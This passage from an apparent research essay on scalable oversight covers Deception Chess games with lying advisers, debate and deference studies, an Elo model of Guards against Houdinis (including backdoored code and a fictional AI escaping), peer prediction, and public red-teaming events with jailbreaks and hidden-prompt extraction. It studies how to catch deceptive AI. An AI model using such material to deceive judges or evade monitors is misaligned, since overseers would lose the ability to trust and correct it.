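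He was much less successful at judging the advisers, and at the end he put 70% on Aphyer being the honest one. Aphyer had given mostly good advice to build trust, planning to betray him later, but the bot's position collapsed before Aphyer had the chance. On move 21, Zane recommended putting the queen in the centre of the board. Aphyer thought this was the best move and invented a worry that the queen might get trapped. An engine later showed that the worry was justified, so the lie had saved Alex from a serious mistake that Zane, the honest adviser, had recommended.

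Zane's good advice could look suspicious too. On move 30, Zane suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning endgame, but the others were too wary to accept. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should sometimes hold back a correct move because it looks suspicious. That might win more trust, but it would make the adviser less honest.

The second player, Max, was new to chess, and his advisers had Chess.com ratings of about 1900. His opponent was a weaker bot. Max had trouble with chess notation and once moved the wrong pawn. On move 22 one of the liars, Blake, told him to capture a rook with his knight. Conor, the honest adviser, insisted this was a horrible blunder. Max was short of time and took the rook, which let White capture his queen and checkmate him twelve moves later.

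After the game, Max said he was sure that Blake was a liar. He hadn't realised there were two liars, but when Zane told him, he correctly named the other with 90% confidence. Max lost even though he identified both liars, and the player who won had trusted one. However, Max may have become sure about Blake only after the blunder, when it was too late to help.

The advisers in the second game could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with Max, so they had to argue about general strategy, where Conor found it harder to show that his suggestions were better. The argument against weak judges predicts this. But Max was also confused and in a hurry, and either of these could explain the blunder.

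Readers disagreed about whether the confusion spoiled the experiment. Some thought that a beginner who misread the notation would have lost even with three honest advisers. Others replied that people supervising advanced AI will also be confused, and that preventing such errors is part of an honest adviser's job. Three honest advisers could have explained the notation, but Max had reason to suspect anyone who asked him to use up his time. A game with only honest advisers would have shown how much damage the lies did.

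With one win in two games, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 99%. The games also differed in the players, the advisers and the bot, so we can't tell whether the larger gap caused the loss. Nobody measured how Alex or Max would have done alone. Zane had hoped to run many more games but ran only these two.

### Debates about a single move

A player who follows advice through a whole game gets feedback, because a bad position is a reason to doubt whoever recommended the last few moves. Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, removed this feedback by asking readers to choose one move in each of two positions. In each position, an honest and a dishonest "AI" recommended different moves, but Willis wrote all the arguments.

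In the first position, readers saw a finished debate. The honest side argued for moving Black's queen to a safer-looking square, while the dishonest side argued for trading queens. Players rated about 2100, 1900 and 1450, on different scales, all chose the trade, which was the weaker move.

The honest side had argued badly. The 2100 player called its case against the trade "total nonsense", though Willis had meant it sincerely. The 1450 player at first trusted the honest side, then lost confidence because its long main line was impossible to check and left out a better move. That player spent so much effort on the honest side's argument that they had little left for the other side's. A tired judge may trust the first adviser they examine less because they have looked harder for its faults.

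Two other readers leaned towards the right move. One, rated about 1400, distrusted the dishonest side for ignoring some of the opponent's options. The other reasoned about the puzzle's author rather than the chess, guessing that the less natural move must have come from a computer. Willis acknowledged that the position was also a poor choice because both moves left Black better off.

The second position had a clearer answer. The honest adviser's move, pushing a pawn one square, kept White ahead by the equivalent of two pawns. The liar recommended pushing the same pawn two squares, which would leave White two pawns behind. Readers could question each adviser, but the advisers couldn't respond to each other.

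One reader questioned both advisers at length, concealed some analysis from them, and bluffed about ignoring their advice to test their reactions. The reader then chose the liar's move with 75% confidence. The liar had claimed that if Black captured a certain pawn, White would win material through a series of exchanges. The honest adviser had responded to the bluff by mentioning that nearly the same exchanges, after a different first move, won material but left Black slightly better. The reader never asked whether this also applied to the liar's move, and asked mostly about a different reply by Black.

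The reader missed a strong hint, even though the advisers were far from superhuman. Willis was weaker than the 2100 player and had no practice at writing persuasive lies. A handful of volunteers is too few to establish how often people would make this mistake, but the case shows that a judge can ask many sensible questions without asking the one that matters.

One way to direct a judge to that question is to have the advisers work together to reduce their dispute to a simpler point that the judge can check. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that this improved weak judges' accuracy by an average of 12.9% over ordinary debate. In Willis's second position, the point would have been who stands better after the exchanges. The reader might not have known even then, since they still couldn't see why Black was winning after studying the line with an engine.

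Two opposing advisers are probably still better than one who may be lying. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which human and AI judges were more accurate when they heard a debate than when they heard a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In the experiments with people, many errors occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

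*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes that a judge ignore how persuasive the adviser is and accept a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If each check had a one-half chance of passing a false claim and the checks were independent, a false claim would pass ten of them about once in a thousand times. The judge would first have to find ten such checks, which is easier when the claim is about a computer program than when it is about a chess plan.

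### Tournament players who ignored good advice

Even honest advice is useful only if people know when to follow it. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) tested this with 102 tournament chess players in Lebanon in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*. Each player assessed 20 positions by choosing which side was ahead and whether the lead was slight or large. The correct answers came from a chess engine.

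The players had eight minutes for each set of ten positions. They then saw an adviser's answers, without any reasons, and had four minutes to change their own. One adviser, an International Master rated 2335, got 75% right and was rated higher than any of the players. The other, a casual player, got 15% right, worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Some players knew which adviser they had, while others knew only that the two were equally likely. One randomly chosen answer earned $10 if it was correct.

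| | Lower-rated half | Higher-rated half |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the master's answers | 32.9% | 41.2% |
| Correct afterwards | 42.5% | 50.8% |
| Kept their own answer when they knew the master disagreed | 46.8% | 52.5% |
| Adopted the master's answer in those cases | 39.2% | 42.5% |
| Shortfall from the best simple policy, in percentage points | 30.0 | 22.0 |

The best simple policy was to follow whichever source was more likely to be right, which nearly always meant copying the master. Both groups improved by 9.6 percentage points, but the weaker players could have gained more, so they missed out on more by sticking to their own answers. Bouacida and colleagues suggest that players may have done this out of overconfidence or a wish to stay in control. Players had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

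When players didn't know who the adviser was, they showed no sign of being able to tell good advice from bad. This is discouraging for weaker judges, but the players were given only an answer, with no reasoning. An explanation would have given them something to check, and the adviser more opportunity to mislead them.

The experiment also deliberately used human advisers, because chess players already treat engines as the authority. Players might therefore resist an AI adviser less. That would have improved scores in Lebanon, but a player who copies every answer isn't checking the advice.

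### Evaluators who defer to the model

A person and an AI model can do better together than either does alone, even if the person doesn't check the model's reasoning. In *Confirmation Bias*, a 2026 paper for the AI conference AAAI, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue that this may have happened in an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than unaided people or the model alone, which looked like evidence that non-experts can supervise a model.

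Recchia and colleagues found in the transcripts that people sent the model an average of 4.52 messages on factual questions they answered correctly and 5.60 on those they got wrong. People did best when they sent none. The researchers suggest that many people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 60, for an expected score of 55. A model gets 70% of each group right. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the rest, the team scores 40 + 42, or 82, even though the person hasn't caught any errors in the model's reasoning. If a better model gets all 40 of the familiar questions and 50 of the others right, it scores 90 alone, and the same strategy adds nothing.

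The transcripts are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, even among people who examine the model's arguments carefully. The pattern also didn't appear in a second task, where people answered questions about long stories they had no time to read. Few people would have known those answers in advance, so the strategy would have been of little use.

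Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, which got 75% right by itself. People who chatted with it got 69%. Others also saw the model's arguments for both answers and got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's own score.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first stated how confident they were in each option, then saw GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

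The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it got 74%. Anyone who had copied GPT-4's answers would have got 75%. Even when GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after their research, and several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

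The participants had some ability to detect errors, since their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right. They were also judging subjects they didn't know, with help from a model that is now very old. Recchia and colleagues note that expert judges might show less of this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for existing beliefs.

The Lebanese players trusted their adviser too little, and the freelancers may have trusted GPT-4 too much. The players had years of practice and had already committed to an answer, while most of the freelancers had little knowledge of their own. A hobbyist auditing a superhuman system in a familiar subject is about as skilled as the players but may trust the system as much as the freelancers trusted GPT-4, a combination that neither experiment tested.

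### A model of oversight and the rating gap

Engels and colleagues tried to calculate how oversight gets harder as the gap in ability grows. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, who has to detect or prevent bad behaviour, and a Houdini, who tries to get away with it. Each AI model gets one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, based on its results. The Elo formula then converts the two players' ratings into the Guard's chance of winning.

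These ratings measure skill at one particular game. To connect them to general ability, Engels and colleagues use a curve with a flat start, a straight slope and a flat end:

- if g ≤ g₁, E(g) = E₁
- if g₁ < g < g₂, E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁)
- if g ≥ g₂, E(g) = E₂

Here g is the general rating and E(g) is the rating at the game. Below g₁ a player is too weak to play sensibly. Above g₂ the player has mastered the game, and extra ability makes no difference. In between, each extra point of general rating adds α points to the rating at the game.

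Engels and colleagues first tested the curve on a counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who can reach 1, 6, 11 and 16 always wins. Weak AI models wrote poor programs for the game, and the programs improved with stronger models until the models found the winning strategy.

The slope, which is the number of points a player gains at the game for each point of general ability, matters as much as the gap. If a Guard and a Houdini start with equal general ability and equal ratings at the game, and the Houdini then gains 400 points of general ability, the effect depends on its slope. With a slope of 1.5, the Houdini gains 600 points at the game, and the Guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 3%. With a slope of 0.25, it gains only 100 points, and the Guard's chance falls to 36%. A good oversight method would therefore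 let extra general ability help the Guard a lot and the Houdini very little.

Engels and colleagues also calculate the chance of success for what they call nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose both slopes are 1, the Guard has a 400-point advantage at equal general ability, and the target is 400 points stronger. A single step then has a 50% chance of success. Two steps of 200 points have a 76% chance each, or 58% together. Four steps of 100 points have an 85% chance each but only 52% together, so adding more steps eventually lowers the overall chance.

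| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated nested success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve; debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one secret killer among the players | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
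| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Guards improve; Houdinis barely do | 9.4% |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) correctly reports that debate had the highest success rate of the four games, but the comparison makes debate look more successful than it was. A judge who guesses at random is right 50% of the time, so debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance. Engels and colleagues point out that players who acted at random in the other games would almost never win.

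The 400-point figures are also extrapolations. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Their models' ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a gap of only 274 points. They assumed that the straight lines continue beyond that range and that each step of nested oversight is independent, although one model's undetected fault could make the next step more likely to fail.

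The individual games are also simplified. The debate results came from 20 questions in each of four sets, and on one set stronger models were not much better as judges or debaters. The debaters always argued against each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. In Backdoor Code, stronger models produced more hidden faults that worked, but their working faults were no harder to detect. The steeper slope for Houdinis in that game therefore reflects better programming more than better deception.

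### The missing results for people

All the Guards and Houdinis were AI models. Engels and colleagues illustrate the flat start of the curve with toddlers, who never win at chess, but they fitted no curve to human judges. So nobody can use a hobbyist's chess rating to calculate their chance of catching a bad adviser. The calculation needs a rating for skill as a Guard, which may not match skill at chess. Alex won his game while misjudging his advisers, and the stronger Lebanese players were no more willing than the weaker ones to accept the master's corrections.

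Human judges may also respond to arguments differently from AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what both kinds of judge believed before a debate, and its title gives the main result. If that difference holds for chess or geography, curves based on AI judges will underestimate how much a debate can help a person.

A reader of the Deception Chess reports proposed an experiment that could supply some of the missing data without deceptive advisers. A player would first play a series of games with advice from one engine, then more with advice from stronger engines, to measure how much each improves the player's results. The player would then get advice from two engines without knowing which was stronger. If the player could tell them apart, the results should be close to those with the better engine alone. Varying the engines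 would show whether it is harder to distinguish engines rated 2700 and 3300 than engines rated 1800 and 2100. The reader also suspected that people might side with the worse engine because its moves are closer to the ones they would have chosen.

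## How to organise an audit by hobbyist experts

An organiser can test how far to trust a group of auditors by slipping in some explanations already known to be flawed and counting how many the auditors catch. These seeded errors are the main new element in the procedure below. Most of the other steps have precedents, though apparently nobody has combined them all in one audit by hobbyists. Several precedents come from *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of AI-written solutions with experts' notes on the errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues presented it at the AAAI conference (2026) and give more detail in an extended version (2025).

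1. Choose a task with ground truth, and pick the items before seeing the system's answers. Tried: Talreja and colleagues used Street View scenes with known coordinates.
2. Recruit by rating, then test how well each recruit judges explanations, since a rating measures only play. Tried for ratings, with GeoGuessr champions and Lichess players. The extra test is a proposal.
3. Hide which system wrote the explanation, and hide the right answer until the auditor has judged the reasons. Tried separately: IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes an event that gave the models codenames, and the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* worked without the answer key. Hiding both from hobbyists is a proposal.
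4. Have three or more people mark each item without seeing one another's marks. Tried: three lawyers did this for each legal argument in *FindTheFlaws*.
5. Mix in known errors, along with explanations known to be sound. This is a proposal for hobbyist audits.
6. Settle disagreements by a rule fixed in advance, and keep a separate category for items that remain in dispute. Tried: when programmers disagreed about 32 programs in *FindTheFlaws*, a computer science lecturer decided.
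7. Publish the number of items, flags and disputes, along with how often auditors caught the seeded errors and wrongly flagged the sound items. Tried for the counts. The auditors' own rates depend on step 5, so publishing them is a proposal too.

### Why one auditor isn't enough

Suppose an audit covers 1,000 explanations, of which 100 are flawed, and each auditor flags 70% of the flawed explanations and 10% of the sound ones. One auditor alone would flag 70 flawed explanations and 90 sound ones, so only 70 of the 160 flags, or about 44%, would be correct. As with Merlin's reports of Philadelphia Vireos, false flags outnumber correct ones because sound explanations are so common.

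With three auditors, the organiser can count an item as flawed only if at least two of them flag it. Suppose each auditor, working independently, has a 70% chance of catching a given flaw and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a given sound item. The chance that at least two catch the flaw is then 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or 78.4%. The chance that at least two wrongly flag the sound item is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

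| Rule | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| Any one of three | 97 | 244 | 29% |
| Two of three | 78 | 25 | 76% |
| All three | 34 | 1 | 97% |
| Two of three, all making identical mistakes | 70 | 90 | 44% |

These calculations assume that the auditors make their mistakes independently. If all three learned the same wrong rule from the same guide, they will flag the same sound explanations and miss the same flaws. If their marks are identical, the second and third auditors add nothing and the figure falls back to 44%.

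A partial overlap in the auditors' errors also makes their flags much less reliable. Suppose that half of each auditor's 90 false flags come from a shared guide and the rest are independent. All three will then flag the same 45 sound items, and about seven others will get two flags by chance. This raises the number of false flags from 25 to 52 and lowers the share of flags that are right from 76% to 60%. GeoGuessr players often learn from the same public guides, so an organiser should ask recruits what they studied and try to mix people who learned in different ways.

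Three marks on each of 1,000 items means 3,000 marks, or 250 hours at five minutes each. It is less work for one person to mark everything and two others to mark only what that person flagged, which takes 1,320 marks. If a flag is kept when at least one of the other two agrees, the audit leaves about 64 true flags and 17 false ones. This plan misses more flaws than marking every item three times, and the later auditors may guess that everything they see has already been flagged. Mixing in some unflagged items would help with the guessing.

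### From flags to an error rate

The number of flags is a poor estimate of the number of flaws. In the example, one auditor flags 16% of the explanations when only 10% are flawed. If the organiser has measured the auditor's catch rate and false-alarm rate on seeded items, a simple formula corrects for this:

share flawed = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or 10%.

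The correction is only as accurate as the measured catch and false-alarm rates. If an auditor catches 35 of 50 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 56% to 81%, which would put the share of flawed explanations somewhere between 8.5% and 13%. The false-alarm rate matters even more. If it were 13% instead of 10%, the estimate would fall to about 5%. An organiser therefore needs plenty of explanations known to be sound, as well as plenty of known errors.

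### Weighting auditors by their record

A simple vote gives careful and careless auditors equal weight. To weight auditors by past accuracy, the organiser can start with the odds that an explanation is flawed and update them with each auditor's verdict. If an auditor flags the explanation, the organiser multiplies the odds by that auditor's catch rate divided by their false-alarm rate. If the auditor passes it, the multiplier is the share of flawed explanations they miss divided by the share of sound ones they pass.

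In the example, the starting odds are 1 to 9. A flag from an ordinary auditor multiplies them by 0.7/0.1, or 7, which makes them 7 to 9, the same 44% as before. A pass multiplies them by 0.3/0.9, or one third.

If a stronger auditor catches 90% of flaws and wrongly flags only 2% of sound items, that person's flag multiplies the odds that an item is flawed by 45. When the stronger auditor flags an item that two ordinary auditors pass, the odds come to 5 to 9, a 36% chance that it is flawed. The chance is also 36% when the two ordinary auditors flag an item that the stronger one passes. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, so both items deserve another look, but a majority vote would dismiss the stronger auditor's flag and uphold the other two.

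Multiplying the odds also assumes that auditors make mistakes independently, so the organiser would be much too confident if the auditors relied on the same guide. An auditor's accuracy may vary by topic. Someone who reliably judges explanations about European road signs may be no better than average on African vegetation, so they should have a separate weight for each topic if there are enough seeded items to estimate it.

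A reviewer's track record should be measured against ground truth wherever possible. For each area of law, Recchia and colleagues chose as primary reviewer the person whose marks agreed most with the other reviewers'. This is reasonable when there's no better measure, but it favours people who share the common view. iNaturalist's rule for choosing validators does the same.

### Scoring auditors without an answer key

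Some explanations, such as a claim about why a quiet chess move is useful, have no answer key. Peer prediction methods score people in such cases by how well their answers help to predict other people's.

In their slides, Qiu, Carroll and Allen illustrate the idea with a puzzle: how many times does a circle of radius 1 turn when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3? Most people say three, because the larger circumference is three times the smaller, but the answer is four, because the trip around the circle adds a turn. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say three, while someone who says three is unlikely to predict an answer of four. An organiser who can't solve the puzzle could use this difference to identify the better reasoner. A majority vote would pick the wrong answer. An answer key might too, since the problem's setter got it wrong when it appeared in the 1982 SAT,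 an American university admissions test.

The full method, from Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, uses a third party to make the predictions. The predictor estimates the probability of Bob's answer, first without and then with Alice's answer. Alice's score is

log P(Bob's answer, given Alice's) − log P(Bob's answer)

If Alice's answer raises the predictor's estimate from 20% to 60%, she scores log 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, she scores about −0.7. The method repeats this for every pair of people and rewards the predictor for accurate probabilities. The predictor can know much less than Alice or Bob.

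Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts with the same expectations, nobody can gain by lying as long as the others are honest. Real auditors differ, so a second proof drops that assumption but needs a large and varied group. A sufficient number of participants is

(16K / ε) × log(K/ε + A/δ)

with at least as many predictors. K combines limits on how much one answer can reveal about another and how much people's expectations differ. The most anyone can gain by lying is ε, A is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With K at 1, ε at 0.1, two possible answers and δ at 0.05, the formula gives 626 participants. Smaller groups may work in practice, but a panel of a dozen chess players wouldn't have this guarantee.

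The experiments used language models instead of people. An AI model acting as an ordinary judge did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100-fold. This is promising for weak overseers, but nobody has shown that peer prediction also works with a group of hobbyists.

Peer prediction also rewards honesty more directly than accuracy. If most auditors learned from the same mistaken guide that a certain pole occurs only in Bulgaria, their honest answers will predict one another very well. An auditor who knows better could write that most players believe this but are wrong. Auditors can't explain this by ticking a box, so an organiser who tries peer prediction should probably collect written reasons.

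When some items have an answer key, simpler checks may be better. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares peer prediction, supplemented by occasional checks against the truth, with a scheme that ignores other people's answers and uses only the checks. For the peer-prediction methods it covers, the simpler scheme never needs more checks than they do to make honesty worthwhile. Seeded errors provide such checks, so it makes sense to use them first and save peer prediction for claims that nobody can check.

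### Where to find errors to seed

*FindTheFlaws* is the most obvious source of ready-made errors, because experts have recorded what is wrong in each flawed solution or argument.

| Set | Items | Where the flaws came from | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | 319 | GPT-4's own mistakes | Clinicians |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | 396 | GPT-4 drafted them, and experts revised most to fool non-experts | Specialists, mostly with PhDs |
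| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics and related subjects) | 190 | GPT-4 inserted an error at a known step | The research team |
| Python650 (programming) | 1,296 | GPT-4 inserted bugs and argued for and against each program | Hired programmers |
| CELS (law, surgery and Lojban) | 452 | Two older GPT models argued for opposite answers | Lawyers, doctors and Lojban speakers |

The Lojban part did come from a hobbyist community. Recchia and colleagues describe one reviewer as an expert with experience in the language since 2009. This reviewer had chaired the committee that defines Lojban and produced its longest translated text. The other had been active in the community for four years. Neither had a rating like those used in chess, so their skill is harder to compare with other speakers'. None of the sets covers chess, GeoGuessr or birds.

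The reviewers found errors in 57% of the Lojban sentences and disagreed about another 16%. They also disagreed about the questions, each of which asked which of two sentences was grammatical. Software had confirmed that one sentence in each pair was, but the second reviewer argued that neither was in 18 of the 48 questions. The first replied that speakers disagree about whether breaking that kind of rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. The researchers labelled the 18 questions as inferior so that others could leave them out. An organiser should also label seeds that experts dispute, because an auditor who "misses" one may simply hold the other view.

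Seeds should also include right answers with bad reasons, which seem to be the hardest errors to diagnose. Recchia and colleagues tested experts and models on arguments that correctly judged whether a program worked but gave a faulty account of why. A human expert's description of the fault matched the recorded one only 26% of the time, and the best model's matched 40% of the time. For a wider set of flawed arguments about programs, the human figure was 60%. Some mismatches may have arisen because an argument had several faults and people picked different ones. Even so, an audit that seeds only wrong answers will probably overstate how many false explanations its auditors catch.

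Auditors' expectations can also affect their judgements. Partway through the medical marking, the researchers told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. One clinician's agreement with the model fell from 69% to 58%, and their agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians, as a group, hardly changed. The later questions were different, so the warning may not explain the whole shift. Still, it would be safer to give every auditor the same information about the error rate before they start.

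For GeoGuessr, an organiser could take the champions' published reasoning chains and change one fact in each, such as the country where a type of bollard is found. A second expert would have to confirm that the altered chain was wrong and the original was right. Auditors who know the published chains might recognise them, so new chains would be better.

Even a careful organiser can seed only errors that some person or program has already recognised. If a superhuman chess system makes a mistake that no human would notice, auditors will probably miss it even if they catch every seeded error.

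### What bounties have found

A bounty pays outsiders for problems they report. In 2021 Twitter offered one for evidence of bias in its image-cropping algorithm, which the company had already stopped using after users found that it favoured white faces. According to Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), people could enter from 30 July to 6 August. Tech Brew (2021) reports that entrants could examine the code and that the prizes totalled $7,000.

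The $3,500 first prize went to an entry showing that the algorithm favoured slimmer people and lighter skin, according to DesignTAXI's *Twitter Pays User $3,500 For Showing Its AI Favors Slimmer People*. The second-placed entry showed that the algorithm cropped out elderly and disabled people. The third used bilingual memes to show that it favoured Latin script over Arabic, and another prizewinner showed that it favoured emoji with lighter skin. 9to5Mac notes that Twitter linked to the winners' code, so other people could repeat the tests. The audit took a week and cost $7,000, which was good value for these results.

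Public red-teaming events, where people try to make AI systems fail, have attracted far more participants. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, 2,244 people tested chatbots from eight developers. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* lists 6,384 submissions, of which the judges accepted 2,702. ITPro Today reports that contestants found it hard to make the chatbots break their own rules but easy to make them say false things. The success rates were 76% for faulty mathematics and 61% for false geography.

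The next year's event required more evidence. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants looked for ways the language model OLMo did not match its documentation. They submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The system logged every prompt and reply, which guarded against the selective posting that affected the case reports about o3.

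The judges wanted proof of systematic failure, but many participants sent single prompts that had worked once. The organisers added a $50 reward for interesting single examples and kept the $500 reward for systematic ones. Participants then submitted so many jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that the organisers stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. But one security engineer, frustrated by early rejections, went on to produce systematic evidence and won $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues doubt he would have persisted without the $50 payments.

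Judging was the bottleneck for McGregor and colleagues, who compare each of the 200 reports to a small scientific paper that needed its own review. They coped by rejecting most reports at a quick first stage. They recommend a reputation system like the one at the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, which can filter reports by the sender's past success, and warn that specialised reports need judges with the same specialism. A hobbyist audit would therefore need some of its best players as judges, leaving fewer to do the marking.

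### Singapore's challenges and user-led audits

IMDA, a Singapore government agency, ran a more structured event in late 2024, where 54 experts in language and culture from nine countries looked for cultural bias in four models. The experts flagged 2,209 responses, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. An online round with 308 participants produced 3,104 flags, of which annotators accepted 1,887.

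Annotators accepted 49.2% of the responses that participants flagged in English and 67.2% of those flagged in the regional languages, which IMDA calls the success rate. This rate mainly measures how often annotators agreed with participants, not how often the models gave biased replies, because it leaves out the replies that nobody flagged.

In January 2026 IMDA invited more than 80 people from 14 countries to a second event, where they tried to extract hidden text from AI applications. IMDA trained participants beforehand and banned them from working together, according to its *Challenge Report* (2026). Each person had different hidden text to find, so copying someone else's result didn't help. A submission either matched the text or didn't, so annotators didn't have to make difficult judgments.

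User-led auditing tools tend to have people work together rather than independently. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a site where people compare a model's outputs side by side, look at other users' findings and discuss their reports. Over three weeks, 45 users tested the image generator Stable Diffusion with it. Developers who saw the results found them useful and could imagine adding the tool to their work. In an earlier trial without the tool, one participant made more insightful comments after including their hobbies in the prompts.

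Sharing findings helps auditors think of new things to test, but it would invalidate the calculation for three independent auditors. An organiser could have auditors first search together for kinds of error, then separately mark a fresh random sample to measure how common each kind is.

The findings also have to reach someone who can act on them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only three accept anonymous reports. One form has seven fields and another has 53. The Anthropic and Google forms they examined cover only security vulnerabilities, so a false explanation for a correct guess may not qualify. Their own system accepts any kind of flaw and can send one report to several organisations. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the exact model version and how the person reporting the flaw accessed it,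 so a hobbyist audit should record both from the start.

### Pay, prizes, co-authorship and status

Paying people is the simplest way to get through a long list of dull items. An organiser who pays for each completed mark can assign every explanation, including those that look fine, to three people. People may rush, but errors planted in the list should expose anyone who does.

Prizes cost less and attract people who enjoy a contest, but they can distort what people report, as the flood of $50 jailbreaks showed. If a correct flag earns money and a wrong one costs nothing, it pays to flag everything. Codeforces discourages careless hacks by deducting points for failed ones. In general, flagging is worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds

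penalty / (reward + penalty)

If the reward for a correct flag equals the penalty for a wrong one, people should flag an explanation only if they think it is more likely flawed than sound. Prizes can also leave most participants with nothing. The security engineer at DEF CON took nearly a third of the money paid out.

Co-authorship suits a small group doing a lot of skilled work, like the three champions who worked on GeoRC. It gives them a say in the design and a reason to care about its quality. It also gives them a stake in the result, so someone else should ideally mark the items and calculate the rates.

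Status may be the most natural reward, since many hobbyists already work hard for a rating that pays nothing. McGregor and colleagues found that Bugcrowd's reputation system motivated people to submit reports. But some iNaturalist volunteers refused to review AI text at all, and a leaderboard probably wouldn't have changed their minds.

No study cited here compares these incentives directly. A sensible trial would pay auditors a flat rate for finishing their share, then rank them publicly by accuracy on the seeded items. The ranking should credit auditors for passing sound explanations as well as for catching errors, or it will encourage the same over-flagging as a badly designed bounty.

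## Training on audit results and carrying them over to other fields

When hobbyists publish an audit, they also publish examples of good explanations that AI developers can train models on. Talreja and colleagues released the champions' reasoning chains for anyone to use, and the GeoSkill system already draws on chains that champion players wrote. People can also supply training data just by playing. *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data* (2025) presents a dataset with 25 million player annotations from games in which two people guess where the same image was taken.

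### GeoAgent and the players' explanations

In *GeoAgent*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain its guesses the way players do. They collected 10,000 explanations of street scenes. About 6,000 came from geography experts and volunteer players, and the rest from public guides to GeoGuessr and a similar game, TuXun. Volunteers had to explain their choice of country but could skip the region and the exact spot. GPT-4o then rewrote all the explanations in one format, so the model was trained on GPT-4o's wording of them.

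The training had two stages. First, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, one of the small models that did badly in GeoRC, learned to imitate the explanations. Then it practised on 20,000 other images. It wrote eight answers for each and learned to favour those with the highest reward:

reward = 1.5 × distance score + 1.0 × name score + 0.5 × consistency score

The distance score is e^(−d/200), where d is the error in kilometres. A perfect guess scores 1, a guess 200 km off scores 0.37, and a guess 1,000 km off scores almost nothing. The name score compares the wording of the predicted and true addresses, so "Hefei" and "Hefei City" count as nearly the same.

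For the consistency score, a second language model reads GeoAgent's reasoning without its conclusion and tries to work out the location. GeoAgent gets 0.1 points if the second model gets the country right, another 0.6 for the region and another 0.3 for the precise place. Short reasoning scores lower, because GeoAgent could otherwise skip the reasoning and just state the answer.

| Version of the model | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | Within 750 km |
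|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of explanations only | 10.4% | 23.8% | 47.1% |
| Imitation, then the consistency reward only | 9.1% | 20.0% | 40.4% |
| All three rewards, no imitation | 13.4% | 23.9% | 58.2% |
| Imitation, then the distance and name rewards | 14.7% | 31.4% | 60.2% |
| Imitation, then all three rewards | 15.7% | 33.4% | 60.4% |

These results are for 3,000 street scenes. Before training, the model placed either 11% or 20% of them within 750 km of their true location, depending on which of Jin and colleagues' tables is right, but it improved a great deal either way. The players' explanations seem to have taught it some geography. When all three rewards were used, adding the explanations raised the share of scenes placed within 200 km from 23.9% to 33.4%, though it made little difference at 750 km.

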